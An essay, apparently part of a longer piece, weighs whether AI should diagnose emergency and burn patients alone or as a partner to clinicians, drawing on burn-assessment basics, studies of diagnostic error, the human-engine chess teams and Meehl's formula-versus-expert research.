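# Can AI replace human judgment in emergency and burn diagnosis, or will it remain a partner?

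## How emergency and burn diagnosis works, and what a machine could take over

Emergency clinicians work out what is wrong with a patient in minutes or hours, usually without having met the patient before. Their first aim is to find or rule out anything that could soon kill or disable the patient. Clinicians in a burn unit usually know what caused the injury, but they still have to assess burn depth, meaning how far the burn reaches into the skin, and total body surface area (TBSA), the percentage of the skin that the burn covers. Depth largely determines whether the wound heals without surgery, and TBSA determines how much fluid the patient needs.

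On some tests drawn from emergency records, artificial intelligence (AI) systems name the right diagnosis more often than physicians do, and some AI imaging systems detect deep burns that burn doctors miss. Some people would let machines diagnose alone, some want clinicians and machines to diagnose together, and others would divide the work by task. These proposals are hard to judge without knowing what clinicians do when they diagnose and how often they get it wrong.

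### One patient, from the door to the ward

Suppose a large pan of boiling water spills onto a 68-year-old woman in her kitchen. An ambulance brings her in with a scald across her front and one arm, and she is short of breath.

A nurse sees her first for triage, which sorts arriving patients by how urgently they need care, usually on a five-level scale. The nurse measures pulse, blood pressure, breathing rate, temperature and blood oxygen and enters the numbers in the electronic record, where software can read them. The nurse also notices that the woman speaks in short phrases and is hoarse, but the hoarseness will be in the record only if the nurse writes it down. It matters because steam can scald the throat, and the swelling can close the airway within hours.

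The physician then takes a history and examines her. The physician asks whether the breathlessness started before or after the water spilled, because if she felt faint and breathless at the stove and dropped the pan, the burn may be the result of a heart attack or a clot in the lung. She is in too much pain to be sure. Her daughter remembers that her mother's ankles began to swell last week. This is in the record because somebody thought to ask. The physician listens to the lungs, looks at the neck veins and presses the calves. Only a line or two of typed findings from this examination goes into the record.

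From this, the physician forms a differential diagnosis, a ranked list of conditions that could explain the illness. This patient's list might include steam injury to the airway, heart failure, a heart attack, a lung clot, pneumonia, and pain with fast breathing. Physicians rank by danger as well as likelihood, so they may test for a lung clot with a 5% chance before a more likely but harmless explanation. The tests (a heart tracing, blood samples, a chest X-ray, perhaps a CT scan or a camera passed into the airway) almost always leave digital records. Choosing them takes judgment, and more testing is not always better. Lin, Burke and colleagues (2025), in *Potential Diagnostic Error for Emergency Conditions, Mortality, and Healthy Days at Home*, list pain, anxiety, allergic reactions and the pursuit of chance findings among the harms of overtesting.

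Meanwhile, someone has to estimate the burn's size. The usual method, the Rule of Nines, assigns each region of the body a fixed percentage of total body surface area, such as 18% for the front of the trunk and 9% for each arm. A scald over the front of her trunk and the front half of one arm comes to 22.5%. *The role of artificial intelligence in burn assessment* (Bhattachan, Ricciuti and colleagues, 2025) counts a burn as severe above 20% in younger adults and above 10% from the age of 60, so hers is severe by either limit.

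Doctors use the TBSA estimate to decide how much fluid to give. The Parkland formula gives 4 millilitres per kilogram of body weight per percent of TBSA over the first 24 hours, or 6.3 litres for a 70-kilogram woman with burns over 22.5% of her body. A physician who wrongly includes skin that is only red might estimate 30%, which raises the total to 8.4 litres. If her heart is failing, the extra two litres could make her breathing worse. Estimating burn size is close to pure measurement, and a good tool may matter more than experience. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Burn Assessment* (Holm, Huss and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that laypeople with assessment aids estimated TBSA more accurately than burn professionals using standard charts.

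Depth is harder to judge, and judging it depends on touch. According to *Technical and Medical Aspects of Burn Size Assessment and Documentation*, a shallow second-degree burn has blisters and a rosy base that turns pale when pressed and then refills with blood. It is very painful, and its hairs are firmly attached. A deep second-degree burn is paler, refills little or not at all, hurts less, and its hairs pull out easily. A third-degree burn is dry, white, leathery and painless. A photograph can show the colour, but not the pain or how firmly the hairs are attached, and showing the refill requires video. Devgan, Bhat and colleagues (2006), in *Modalities for the Assessment of Burn Wound Depth*, add that even sharp photographs lose some of the wound's three-dimensional shape. They also describe burn wound conversion, in which damaged but living tissue around the dead core dies over the following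 days, so a shallow burn can become a deep one.

The last step is to decide whether to admit her, transfer her to a burn centre, or operate. Surgeons want to know whether the wound will close by itself within about three weeks, because scarring becomes very likely after that. They also weigh whether she could survive an anaesthetic, how far away the burn centre is, and what she wants. Some of this is in the record, but they learn what she wants by talking to her.

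### Scoring a diagnosis

Nurses, surgeons and programs can all be judged by the same few measures. In an invented example, 1,000 breathless patients are tested for lung clots, and 50 of them have one.

| | Clot | No clot | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 45 | 95 | 140 |
| No alarm | 5 | 855 | 860 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the test detects, here 45 of the 50 patients with clots, or 90%. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it correctly clears, here 855 of 950, or 90%. Positive predictive value is the share of alarms that are right, here 45 of 140, or about 32%. The test is decent, but about two in three alarms are false because clots are rare in this group, and a 10% error rate among the 950 patients without clots produces 95 false alarms. If half the patients had clots, 90% of the same test's alarms would be right.

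Accuracy, the share of all answers that are correct, does not show this. The test above is 90% accurate, while a test that never raised an alarm would be 95% accurate but miss every clot. The two types of error also have different consequences. For burns, *Critical Review of Burn Depth Assessment Techniques* describes the errors in terms of healing within 21 days: a false positive sends the patient to needless surgery, while a false negative leads to a longer hospital stay and a risk of tight, raised scars.

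### The software, and how far it may act

Three kinds of program matter for this patient, and they take different inputs. A risk score takes numbers and categories, such as age, pulse and blood results, and returns a probability, for instance that she will need intensive care. Some scores are simple enough to add up by hand, and others come from machine learning on thousands of past records. An image classifier takes a picture and returns a label or a coloured map. Most of those used in burn care are convolutional neural networks, programs that learn from labelled examples which patterns of colour, texture and shape go with each answer. As a drawback, Bhattachan and colleagues note that clinicians can see what goes in and what comes out, but not how the layers in between reach the result.

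A large language model (LLM) is an AI system trained on text that can read a patient record and answer in prose. It can write a differential diagnosis from the triage note, the blood results and, if someone recorded it, the daughter's remark about the ankles. Newer models also accept images. In *Multimodal large language model versus emergency physicians for burn assessment*, Aykut, Karayıl and colleagues (2026) gave one of these models standard photographs of fresh burns and had it estimate both TBSA and depth, so the families are already starting to overlap.

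The same program can be given different amounts of autonomy. Decision support only advises a clinician. In a partnership, a clinician and a machine both contribute to a patient's diagnosis, and the clinician decides. Human oversight can require less of the clinician, who reviews the machine's output and can reject it but need not have examined the patient's problem independently. Role separation gives some tasks or cases entirely to the machine and others entirely to clinicians. For example, a hospital might have software estimate TBSA and a physician take the history. Under full automation, staff or devices act on the machine's diagnosis without a clinician reviewing that case. A closed-loop system also carries out treatment. An example would be a pump that measured the woman's urine output and changed her drip rate without waiting for a person.

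The same program can be used at any of these levels without changing its code. A burn classifier that shows the surgeon a coloured map is decision support. If its output books the operating theatre and nobody checks it, that is full automation.

### How often emergency physicians are wrong

*Diagnostic Errors in the Emergency Department* (Newman-Toker, Peterson and Badihian, 2022), a systematic review for the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), contains the best-known estimate. It puts the diagnostic error rate at 5.7% of visits (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 7.1%), or about one patient in 18. Across some 130 million American emergency visits a year, that would mean over 7 million errors and, by the review's further estimates, about 250,000 deaths.

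Error rates vary widely by disease. Emergency physicians initially miss about 1.5% of heart attacks and 56% of spinal abscesses, according to the same review. Errors are more common when symptoms are atypical, such as when a stroke causes only dizziness.

Nine American emergency medicine organisations, including the Emergency Medicine Residents' Association (EMRA), attacked the review in a joint letter, *Multi-Organizational Letter Regarding AHRQ Report on Diagnostic Errors in the Emergency Department* (2022). Their statistical complaint is strong. The 5.7% error rate combines two single-hospital studies. The Spanish study found a 4.1% error rate among patients sent home, and the Swiss study found 12.3% among those admitted. Spain had no residency training in emergency medicine when researchers collected the data, and Switzerland still had none in 2022. The death estimate is weaker still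 because it rests largely on one death in a Canadian study of about 500 patients. Newman-Toker and colleagues acknowledge that such a small study gives an imprecise rate, but they argue that indirect evidence supports it.

The organisations' other main objection is that an emergency diagnosis is primarily meant to identify the immediate threat. An emergency physician who rules out a heart attack and a lung clot may properly write "chest pain" and send the patient for more tests. If a ward team names the cause four days later, the first label was incomplete, but the organisations don't consider it an error. A researcher who scores a program and a physician against the final hospital diagnosis is therefore testing both on a task that emergency physicians regard as secondary.

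Later studies partly answer these complaints. Lin and colleagues looked at 302,837 emergency hospitalisations of older Americans for ten dangerous conditions and asked how often an emergency department had sent the same person home in the previous nine days. After subtracting the visits that such patients would have made anyway, they found that this had happened before 3.2% of the hospitalisations, ranging from 2.1% for spontaneous bleeding in the brain to 15.6% for spinal abscess. This does not refute the AHRQ review's 5.7%, which is a share of all visits rather than of hospitalisations for ten conditions. Because Lin and colleagues had only billing claims, they could not confirm that any given discharge was a mistake.

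Ackfeld, Guechi and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic Discrepancies Between Emergency Department Assessment and Internal Medicine Discharge Diagnosis*, compared emergency and discharge diagnoses for 515 patients at a Swiss hospital. They did not count a changed diagnosis against the emergency department if nobody could reasonably have identified the disease at the time, which answers part of the American objection. A discrepancy remained in 10.1% of patients, not far below the earlier Swiss figure. The sample includes only patients admitted to internal medicine, who were treated mostly by young doctors under senior supervision. In August 2023, AHRQ added errata and an addendum to the review by Newman-Toker and colleagues, but Ackfeld and colleagues still cite its 5.7% figure as the low end of published rates. They report that most studies find 10% to 15%.

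Emergency departments seem to misdiagnose about one patient in 20 overall and one in ten of those they admit, though the American rate is very uncertain. The causes are also disputed. A review by Newman-Toker and colleagues, which relied heavily on malpractice claims, traced nearly 90% of errors to failures of clinical judgment. Organisations that dispute this finding reply that such claims single out individuals by design and that most medical errors come from failing systems. Software that reasons well over a patient's record could prevent many errors if the review is right, but crowding and missing information would undo much of that benefit if the organisations are right.

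### How often burn specialists are wrong

Specialists judge burn depth correctly in about 64% to 80% of cases, according to most published estimates. Bhattachan and colleagues give 64% to 76% for experienced surgeons, and Holm and colleagues give 70% to 80%, measured against a pathologist's reading of the tissue. Fedor, Chaudhry and colleagues (2026) give a lower estimate in *AI in Burn Depth Assessment*, writing that experts misclassify up to 40% of cases. The usual figure for less experienced clinicians is about 50%, which is no better than chance when there are two possible answers and cases are evenly split between them. Rahman, El Masry and colleagues (2025) repeat this figure from earlier literature in *AI-Driven Integrated System for Burn Depth Prediction With Electronic Medical Records*.

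The mix of wounds explains much of the variation in reported accuracy. Clinicians reliably recognise very shallow and very deep burns but make mistakes on those in between, where they must decide whether to graft. In *Multispectral Imaging Of Burn Wounds* (Afromowitz, Callis and colleagues, 1988), surgeons correctly predicted healing in 62% of 55 intermediate sites. A study with many easy wounds will make both clinicians and software look more accurate.

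Timing also matters because burns change. *Assessment of burn depth and burn wound healing potential* (Monstrey, Hoeksema and colleagues, 2008) reports a study in which clinical judgment was right in 52.5% of cases on the third day after injury and 71.4% on the fifth. That difference is about as large as the usual gap between novices and experts.

The information available to the clinician also matters. In *Clinical decision-support for acute burn referral and triage at specialized centres*, burn and emergency specialists judged images on handheld devices. They estimated burn size well, but their judgments of whether surgery was needed had a sensitivity of 75.6% and a specificity of 70.4%. In *Burn Injury Assessment Study (BIAS)*, Carter, Phelan and colleagues (2023) showed photographs to 156 burn care workers, including physicians, nurses and therapists. For wounds that had healed without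 an operation, 29.3% chose to schedule surgery. Years of experience made no measurable difference, which is hard to reconcile with the rise from 50% to 76% with experience. One possible explanation is that much of an expert's advantage comes from touching the wound, which a photograph doesn't allow.

Researchers also use different standards to establish a burn's true depth. Some use a biopsy, which can sample an unrepresentative spot and captures a single moment in a changing wound. Others use laser Doppler imaging, a scan of blood flow in the skin. The choice may affect whether clinicians seem to judge burns too deep or too shallow. Devgan and colleagues report that clinicians most often judge burns too deep. But in *Comparing Artificial Intelligence Guided Image Assessment to Current Methods of Burn Assessment*, clinicians put 150 burn sites in the shallower partial-thickness class and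 the laser scan put only 69 there, which suggests that the clinicians judged burns too shallow.

Healing by day 21 is the most meaningful standard for the patient, but it works only for burns that surgeons do not operate on. Once a surgeon cuts away and grafts a burn, nobody can observe whether it would have healed on its own, so researchers must either exclude it or rely on a biopsy or a panel's opinion.

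## The case for partnership, from Race Against the Machine to the bedside

The argument for partnership owes much to *Race Against the Machine*, a 2011 book about jobs by Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, who directed a research centre on digital business at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). After the recession of 2007 to 2009, American companies had gone back to buying equipment but not to hiring. Brynjolfsson and McAfee argued that this was because computers were taking over skilled tasks faster than workers and companies could adapt.

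Brynjolfsson and McAfee (2012), in a summary of *Race Against the Machine* published under the same title, base their case on a failed forecast. In 2004 the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane had described driving in traffic as impossible to automate and complex communication as very hard to automate. By 2011 Google had a driverless car and IBM's Watson had beaten human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Brynjolfsson and McAfee expected computers to keep moving into work that had seemed safe from automation, but they thought people still led in physical work, general problem solving and creativity, "at least for now".

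*Race Against the Machine* argues that the way to win, in medicine and other fields, is to compete "with machines" rather than against them. Computers are better at routine processing, arithmetic and consistency, but they lack intuition and perform poorly outside a narrow domain. People are "strongest exactly where computers are weak", which creates "a potentially beautiful partnership". Giving workers computers would not be enough, though. Companies would have to reorganise the work around both people and computers, and workers would need new skills.

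Medicine comes first in the list, but a chess example made the argument famous. *Winning the Race With Ever-Smarter Machines*, Brynjolfsson and McAfee's MIT Sloan Management Review article based on the book, cites an essay by former world chess champion Garry Kasparov.

### Two amateurs and three home computers

After losing a match to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, Kasparov began to wonder what a person and a machine could do as partners. *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010) describes his first attempt, a 1998 match against Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in which each player had a PC beside him. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess a month earlier, but this match ended 3–3. The software caught tactical mistakes for both players, so his advantage in calculation disappeared.

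In 2005 the website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament, which anyone could enter with any mix of people and computers. Hydra, a supercomputer built for chess, was no match for a strong player with an ordinary laptop. According to ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005), two amateurs from New Hampshire, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won the final 2.5–1.5 against a grandmaster's team. Cramton's rating was 1685 and Stephen's was just under 1400, while grandmasters usually rate above 2500.

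The two men explain how they did it in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They used three home computers, one borrowed from Cramton's father, and none with more than 512 megabytes of memory. For each move they usually picked at most three candidates, either from experience or because their chess programs (engines) agreed on them. Each man explored different lines, and then they compared the results across engines. They had studied how each engine evaluated different types of position, and Stephen had tested the opening of the decisive game in hundreds of practice games. During that game they once rejected the move that nearly every engine ranked first for one that would force their opponent's queen out of place.

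Kasparov concluded that "weak human + machine + better process" had beaten a strong computer alone and, more remarkably to him, strong players who had machines but a worse process.

One unexpected winner is weak evidence for that conclusion. ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* records that six of the eight quarter-finalists were titled players working with computers, so skill at chess clearly still helped. Cramton and Stephen were also weak only at unaided chess, since few entrants can have known their engines better. Still, the result suggests that a hospital buying diagnostic software should put real effort into working out how doctors will use it.

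### The same argument at the bedside

Applied to diagnosis, the argument has four premises:

1. Machines do some parts of diagnosis better than clinicians.
2. Clinicians do other parts better than machines.
3. Clinicians can tell, often enough, when to follow the machine and when to overrule it.
4. The clinicians' advantages will last as the machines improve.

If the first three hold, a clinician and a machine together will diagnose better than either alone, which is called complementarity. The fourth is necessary only for the claim that the partnership will be permanent.

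The scalded 68-year-old from the previous section shows why the first two are attractive. Software could measure the burn from photographs, calculate the fluids accurately and keep a rare cause of breathlessness on the list of possible diagnoses, even at four in the morning. But a nurse has to notice the hoarseness, a physician has to feel the wound and question the daughter, and somebody has to find out whether the patient would accept an operation to avoid a bad scar. These tasks require examination, conversation, noticing what nobody has written down and weighing what a patient wants, which are the clinical versions of the strengths that Brynjolfsson and McAfee had in mind.

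Some physicians have taken up the argument. Robert Wachter, a hospital physician, interviewed McAfee for a book on computers in medicine. In *My Interview with “Technology Optimist” and 2nd Machine Age Coauthor Andy McAfee* (Society of Hospital Medicine, 2015), he counts *The Second Machine Age*, which Brynjolfsson and McAfee published in 2014, among his favourite books on technology. Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford University, put the argument in a form his colleagues often repeat: radiologists who use AI will replace radiologists who don't. But this is a prediction about careers, and it could come true even if software read scans better alone than with a radiologist, as long as hospitals still required a radiologist to sign the report.

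*What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (Ciancarini and Pareschi, 2026), a review of chess research, distinguishes augmentation from complementarity, which it calls synergy. A machine augments a human if the two together perform better than the human alone. Synergy requires the pair to perform better than either the human or the machine alone. Proving that doctors improve with software therefore proves augmentation, but not synergy.

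In a hypothetical example, a physician correctly diagnoses 70 of 100 patients and a program correctly diagnoses 80. The physician is right about 12 of the 20 patients the program gets wrong, so someone who always knew which of them to believe would get 92 right. If the physician instead starts from the program's answers and overrules 15 of them, correcting 5 errors and spoiling 10 right answers, the pair gets 75 right. That is better than the physician alone, but worse than the program alone and 17 short of the 92 that were possible.

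The success of a partnership therefore depends on knowing when one partner should overrule the other, and chess gives some reason to worry about that. *Modeling the Centaur* (2024) simulated a centaur, the chess term for a human-machine team, by pairing Maia, a program that imitates human players, with Leela, a far stronger engine. Choosing the better partner's move each time would in principle have produced large gains. But an expert could identify only a small part of the situations in which one partner had the advantage, and more expertise soon stopped helping.

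### What became of the human-engine teams

The economist Tyler Cowen promoted freestyle chess as a model for future work in his book *Average Is Over*, but he also warned there that the human contribution might not last. He returned to this doubt in *What are humans still good for?* (2013), a post on the blog Marginal Revolution. He listed four things a person could still do for an engine: steer its search towards promising lines, look harder where engines disagreed, manage the clock, and set traps based on the opponent's known opening moves. Most of these become harder as engines improve. He thought comparing engines might last longest, although the person would have to look deeper and deeper to find a serious disagreement.

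The value of a human partner in chess also depended on the time available. Some players on a chess forum believed that people no longer added anything in 90-minute games, but still did when they had a day for each move. In very fast games, people had been useless for years. If medicine works the same way, a clinician has less to add in the first minutes of an emergency than in the days during which a burn surgeon can watch a wound. But the comparison holds only when the clinician and the machine have the same information, and in those first minutes they often don't.

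Cowen then applied the point to medical scans. Someone trained to help a computer read them might add real value for thirteen years, though improving on the computer would get harder each year, until one day that person contributed nothing.

The chess results moved roughly as he feared, though not smoothly. In June 2007 a 32-processor machine playing without human help came first among 112 entrants in a qualifying stage, according to ChessBase's *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (2007). *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament* (Nickel, 2007) reports that the machine then finished sixth in the final, which a married couple working with an engine won. Even in the best years for human-engine teams, their lead over computers alone depended on the measure. The computer-chess expert Kenneth Regan later found, in *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, that freestyle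 teams from 2005 to 2008 took 85 of the top 100 places for agreement with a strong 2013 engine, but did slightly worse than computers alone on the average size of their errors.

Human-engine chess teams were still ahead of engines alone in 2014. *The Freestyle Battle 2014* (Nickel, 2014) gives the score after 18 of 29 rounds as 53.5 to 42.5 in the teams' favour, with 24 wins, 59 draws and 13 losses. Twenty of the wins came with the white pieces, and Nickel concludes that the advantage almost vanished when a team gained nothing from the opening, so much of what people contributed was preparation before the game. During play they also made errors that no engine would make, such as entering the wrong move. In 2017 an engine called Zor won a freestyle tournament open to both teams and engines, and the best human-engine team came third (Mind Matters, 2018).

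Correspondence chess, in which players have days for each move and may use engines, should be the form of chess where people can contribute longest. By 2016, players were drawing 87% of the games in the world championship final, according to The Washington Times (2016). Jon Edwards won the 32nd championship with only two wins, one of which came from a clerical error. Edwards (2023) writes in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* that strong tournaments now regularly end without a single win. He expects medicine and other professions to come under similar stress within a decade.

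The draws suggest that engines now play so close to perfectly that a person can rarely improve on them, not that people make them worse. Diagnostic software is nowhere near perfect, so a human partner has many more errors to correct. But Ciancarini and Pareschi point out that once a machine is much better than people at a particular decision, a person who intervenes is far more likely to spoil it than improve it. They think people then contribute through other work, such as setting goals, choosing tools and handling exceptions.

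The people who do well at that work may not be the existing experts. Krakowski, Luger and Raisch (2023) compared the same chess players' results in conventional, human-engine and engine-only tournaments. Skill at working with engines was unrelated, or even negatively related, to ordinary chess skill. If that carries over to hospitals, a department's best diagnostician could be a poor choice to supervise its software.

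### Collins's criticism, and the authors' second thoughts

Jason Collins, who writes about behavioural economics, attacks the chess story in *Don't Touch the Computer*, a 2017 article in Behavioral Scientist. He starts with the best case for a human partner, taken from the psychologist Paul Meehl. A formula gives someone a 90% chance of going to the cinema on Friday, but then you learn that they are in hospital with a broken leg. The formula has no variable for broken legs, so a person should overrule it.

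Collins complains that people too often think they have found a "broken leg", an exceptional fact that justifies overriding an algorithm. In freestyle chess, grandmasters lost games because they interfered too often, while the best players overruled their engines only a handful of times in a game. He also describes an experiment by Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues in which people predicted how well business students would do. Most participants chose not to use an algorithm they had already watched outperform them, and this cost them money. Collins accepts that a "humble but skilled" person might add something, but he doubts that training can produce many such people. He expects machines to replace people "decision by decision".

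The daughter's remark about her mother's ankles is a broken leg in Meehl's sense, but newer software changes his example. An old risk score had a fixed list of inputs, so a clinician who learned something outside the list could use it only by overruling the score. A large language model accepts any fact that someone can put into words. The physician still has to get the remark out of the daughter, which remains a human strength, but could then type it in and let the model revise its list of possible diagnoses. That weakens one of the reasons for letting the human decide.

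Brynjolfsson and McAfee moved some way towards Collins in *Machine, Platform, Crowd* (2017). They call the familiar arrangement, in which computers do the arithmetic and record keeping and people use their judgment, the "standard partnership". Six years earlier they had called a similar arrangement beautiful, but now they write that the standard partnership "sometimes doesn't work very well at all", and that removing human judgment altogether often gives better results. Collins (2018) quotes the relevant chapter at length in *People should use their judgment … except they’re often lousy at it*.

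Their evidence includes a review of 136 comparisons between experts and formulas, on questions that included diagnosing heart disease. The experts clearly won only 6% of the time, and in almost all of those cases they had more data than the formula. They also quote Chris Snijders, a sociologist who tested purchasing managers against a statistical model. Managers who saw the model's predictions did better than those who didn't, but the model alone did better still, the same pattern as in the invented example above.

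Brynjolfsson and McAfee therefore propose reversing the standard partnership, so that people's judgments become numbers that go into the model and the model decides. A burn surgeon might score how quickly the colour returned and how firmly the hairs were attached, and a program would combine those scores with a photograph to estimate depth. The surgeon's examination would still matter, but if nobody reviewed the estimate, the surgeon would only be supplying data to a fully automated decision. Brynjolfsson and McAfee would also let people keep a commonsense check in some cases and remove them entirely in others.

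Their other proposal is to "keep score" by recording every time a person overrules the machine and checking who was right. This is sensible, but harder in a burn unit than in a purchasing department. If a surgeon grafts a burn that the program predicted would heal, no one can see whether it would have healed without the graft. It is easier to check the result when the surgeon waits on a burn that the program predicted would not heal, so the count could mislead.

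Brynjolfsson defended partnership again in a 2022 essay, "The Turing Trap", but on different grounds. He argues that when machines imitate and replace people, workers lose economic and political bargaining power to whoever controls the technology. When machines extend what people can do, workers keep that power, and society gains new abilities as well as cheaper versions of old ones. He thinks engineers, executives and governments have too much incentive to automate. These are reasons to care about how hospitals use AI, but they have little bearing on accuracy, so a reader could agree with all of them and still want software to judge burn depth.

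The prediction that human strengths will last is the weakest part of the original argument. In *You can't run with the machines*, the programmer Vivek Haldar notes that Brynjolfsson and McAfee dismissed Levy and Murnane's list of things computers could not do, then offered their own. He calls running with the machines "a temporary strategy at best". The 2012 description of computers as lost outside a predefined domain is already partly out of date. They still cannot press on a wound, but they can now hold a conversation about almost any illness.

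### Why medicine might be different

A defender of partnership can answer that chess was always a poor guide to medicine. Kasparov calls chess a "100 percent information game" because both players can see the whole board, whereas doctors have incomplete information about a patient who arrives in an ambulance. Chess players also agree on what counts as winning, which is not always true of the people involved in a medical decision.

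On the forum LessWrong, in a discussion started by avturchin, the writer Gwern Branwen objects that Cowen and Kasparov were happy to generalise from chess, a game with full information, while the lesson suited them. His objection seems right. Anyone who sets aside the decline of human-engine teams because medicine is different from chess has to set aside the 2005 tournament as well, so the case for partnership needs its own clinical evidence.

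Hidden information alone does not protect the human role either. Kasparov's example of a game with hidden information was poker, and he noted in 2010 that computers were improving at it. Programs have since beaten top professionals. Unlike a poker player, who cannot look at an opponent's cards, a clinician can uncover hidden facts by asking the daughter, pressing the calves or lifting the dressing. The human advantage comes from collecting facts the machine lacks, and it shrinks whenever somebody records those facts or a sensor captures them.

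This leaves open whether the person who collects the facts should also make the diagnosis. The best reason to keep the two tasks together is that each depends on the other. The physician presses the calves because a lung clot is already on her list of possible diagnoses, and what she finds changes what she asks next. A supporter of automation could reply that a program can suggest the next question and a nurse can ask it. The case for partnership is strongest where useful findings are ones that no list would have prompted, such as a hoarse voice that a nurse notices while doing something else.

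The disagreement about goals supports a narrower human role. Even if a program correctly predicts that the woman's burn will take more than three weeks to heal, she and her doctor must still decide whether to operate. She may prefer a scar to an anaesthetic that her heart might not survive. This is a choice about treatment, and they could make it just as well if software alone had diagnosed the burn. A patient's wishes affect the diagnosis itself mainly when someone must decide how far to investigate. A patient who dreads more tests may reasonably decline a scan for a clot that has a 5% chance of being there, and no accuracy score can show that this choice was wrong.

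## The case for full automation, and for dividing the work by task

Collins borrowed the broken-leg example from Paul Meehl, who used it as an exception to a rule that favoured machines. In his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl asked whether an expert who thinks a case over predicts better than a formula that uses the same facts. Only about 20 comparisons existed, and he concluded that they strongly favoured the formula. His finding is still the best starting point for the case for full automation.

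### Experts against formulas

*Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) describes two ways of turning facts about a person into a prediction. In the clinical method, someone thinks the facts over, perhaps with colleagues. In the mechanical method, an equation or another fixed procedure produces the prediction. Either method can use test results, life history or an interviewer's ratings, so the comparison is between ways of combining information, not of collecting it. A nurse's rating of how ill a patient looks, for example, could go into the equation.

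*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled the 136 studies of health and human behaviour that later helped to change Brynjolfsson and McAfee's minds. Mechanical methods were about 10% more accurate than experts on average. They were much more accurate in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, while experts were clearly more accurate in only about 6%. In the remaining studies, roughly half the total, the two were about equally accurate. Equal accuracy also supports the case for automation, because a formula costs almost nothing to run and is available at night.

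The philosophers Bishop and Trout conclude from this research that experts would sometimes do better to hand their cases over to a formula simple enough for a bright eight-year-old to use, and then follow the child's answer.

This evidence applies only partly to emergency diagnosis. The formulas were used to answer questions that somebody had already chosen. A score for lung clots is useful once a physician has thought of clots, and thinking of them is often the hard part. LLMs can list possible diagnoses themselves, but they are not formulas in Meehl's sense. Statisticians fit a formula's weights to the known outcomes of earlier patients, whereas an LLM learns mostly from text. The 136 studies are good evidence that experts can be outperformed, but not that any particular LLM outperforms them.

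A physician may also know of a "broken leg", a plain fact that a formula cannot use. Suppose a nurse drew the scalded woman's blood from just above a running drip. The results reflect the drip fluid as much as her blood, and a physician who knows this should disregard any diagnosis that software based on them. A feeling that she looks too well to have a clot is different, because formulas have matched or beaten that kind of judgment since the 1950s.

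Supporters of partnership can fairly reply that emergency staff often know something decisive that the software doesn't, because records there are minutes old, incomplete and sometimes about the wrong patient. Supporters of automation could probably best answer by letting staff correct the facts but not the conclusion. For example, a nurse could flag a suspect sample, a colleague could take a new one, and the software could run again, though this works only for mistakes that somebody notices.

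### Tired doctors and missing specialists

*Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology*, a 2026 review, attributes human readers' errors largely to perception, fatigue and distraction. AI errors more often come from unfamiliar kinds of cases or missing context. A burn classifier will return the same map for the same photograph at noon and at four in the morning, but few surgeons could promise to be that consistent.

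The argument from consistency is weaker for LLMs, which can give different answers to the same record on different runs. Consistent software will also repeat any error for every similar patient. Supporters of partnership add that a doctor's fatigue is a reason to use software as a second reader, but not to replace the doctor.

The shortage of burn specialists is a better argument, because it means the software should be compared with the clinicians patients see first. These are usually emergency nurses or physicians, and inexperienced clinicians judge burn depth correctly only about half the time. Software could be worse than a burn surgeon and still improve on the care that most patients get on the first day. It might also save time, since even specialists judge depth much better on the fifth day than on the third.

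One trial outside emergency care suggests how much human involvement can slow treatment. According to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), patients with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days for patients whose physicians made the adjustments. But these patients already had a diagnosis, and an insulin dose is easier to correct later than an operation.

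Partnership between physicians and AI is also a reasonable response to the shortage of specialists. A hospital can give an inexperienced physician the same software as decision support, or send the photograph to a burn centre. Full automation is better only if the physician makes the software's answer worse, or if waiting for the specialist harms the patient.

### The reviewer who adds errors

The most prominent recent case for automation centres on the claim that physicians make the answer worse. It appeared in the medical journal JAMA in August 2026, in an essay by the University of Pennsylvania oncologist and bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel, his colleague Abe Baker-Butler, the investor Vinod Khosla and Khosla's son Neal. They argue that LLMs already rival or outperform physicians at gathering information, diagnosing, choosing tests, recommending treatment and managing some chronic diseases.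 As AI improves, they write, "having humans in the loop will likely worsen patient care" (quoted by Southwick (2026), in *Ezekiel Emanuel*).

Emanuel explained the reasoning to Southwick using the example of a system that is right 99.9% of the time. Doctors who correct it will sometimes replace a right answer with a wrong one, and once the system's own errors are rare enough, doctors introduce more errors than they catch.

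The arithmetic is easy to check. Suppose a reviewer catches half of a program's errors and wrongly overrules 1% of its correct answers. For 100,000 patients, the result depends on how good the program is:

| Program's accuracy | Errors caught | Right answers spoiled | Effect of the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10,000 | 800 | 9,200 fewer errors |
| 98% | 1,000 | 980 | 20 fewer errors |
| 99.9% | 50 | 999 | 949 more errors |

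More generally, review reduces errors only when *e* × *c* is greater than (1 − *e*) × *f*, where *e* is the program's error rate, *c* is the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and *f* is the share of its right answers that the reviewer changes to wrong ones. With the numbers above, the two sides are equal when the program's error rate is about 2%.

Emanuel's 99.9% was hypothetical, and the results he and his co-authors cite are far lower. In one comparison, OpenAI's o3 model ranked the correct final diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while physicians did so in 15.9% of a subset of 302. Whether review helps depends on the reviewer's judgment as well as the program's accuracy. A reviewer who is usually wrong about such cases will catch fewer than half of the program's errors. If the program is wrong 40% of the time, a reviewer who corrected 10% of its errors and changed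 10% of its right answers to wrong ones would fix 4 cases in every 100 and spoil 6.

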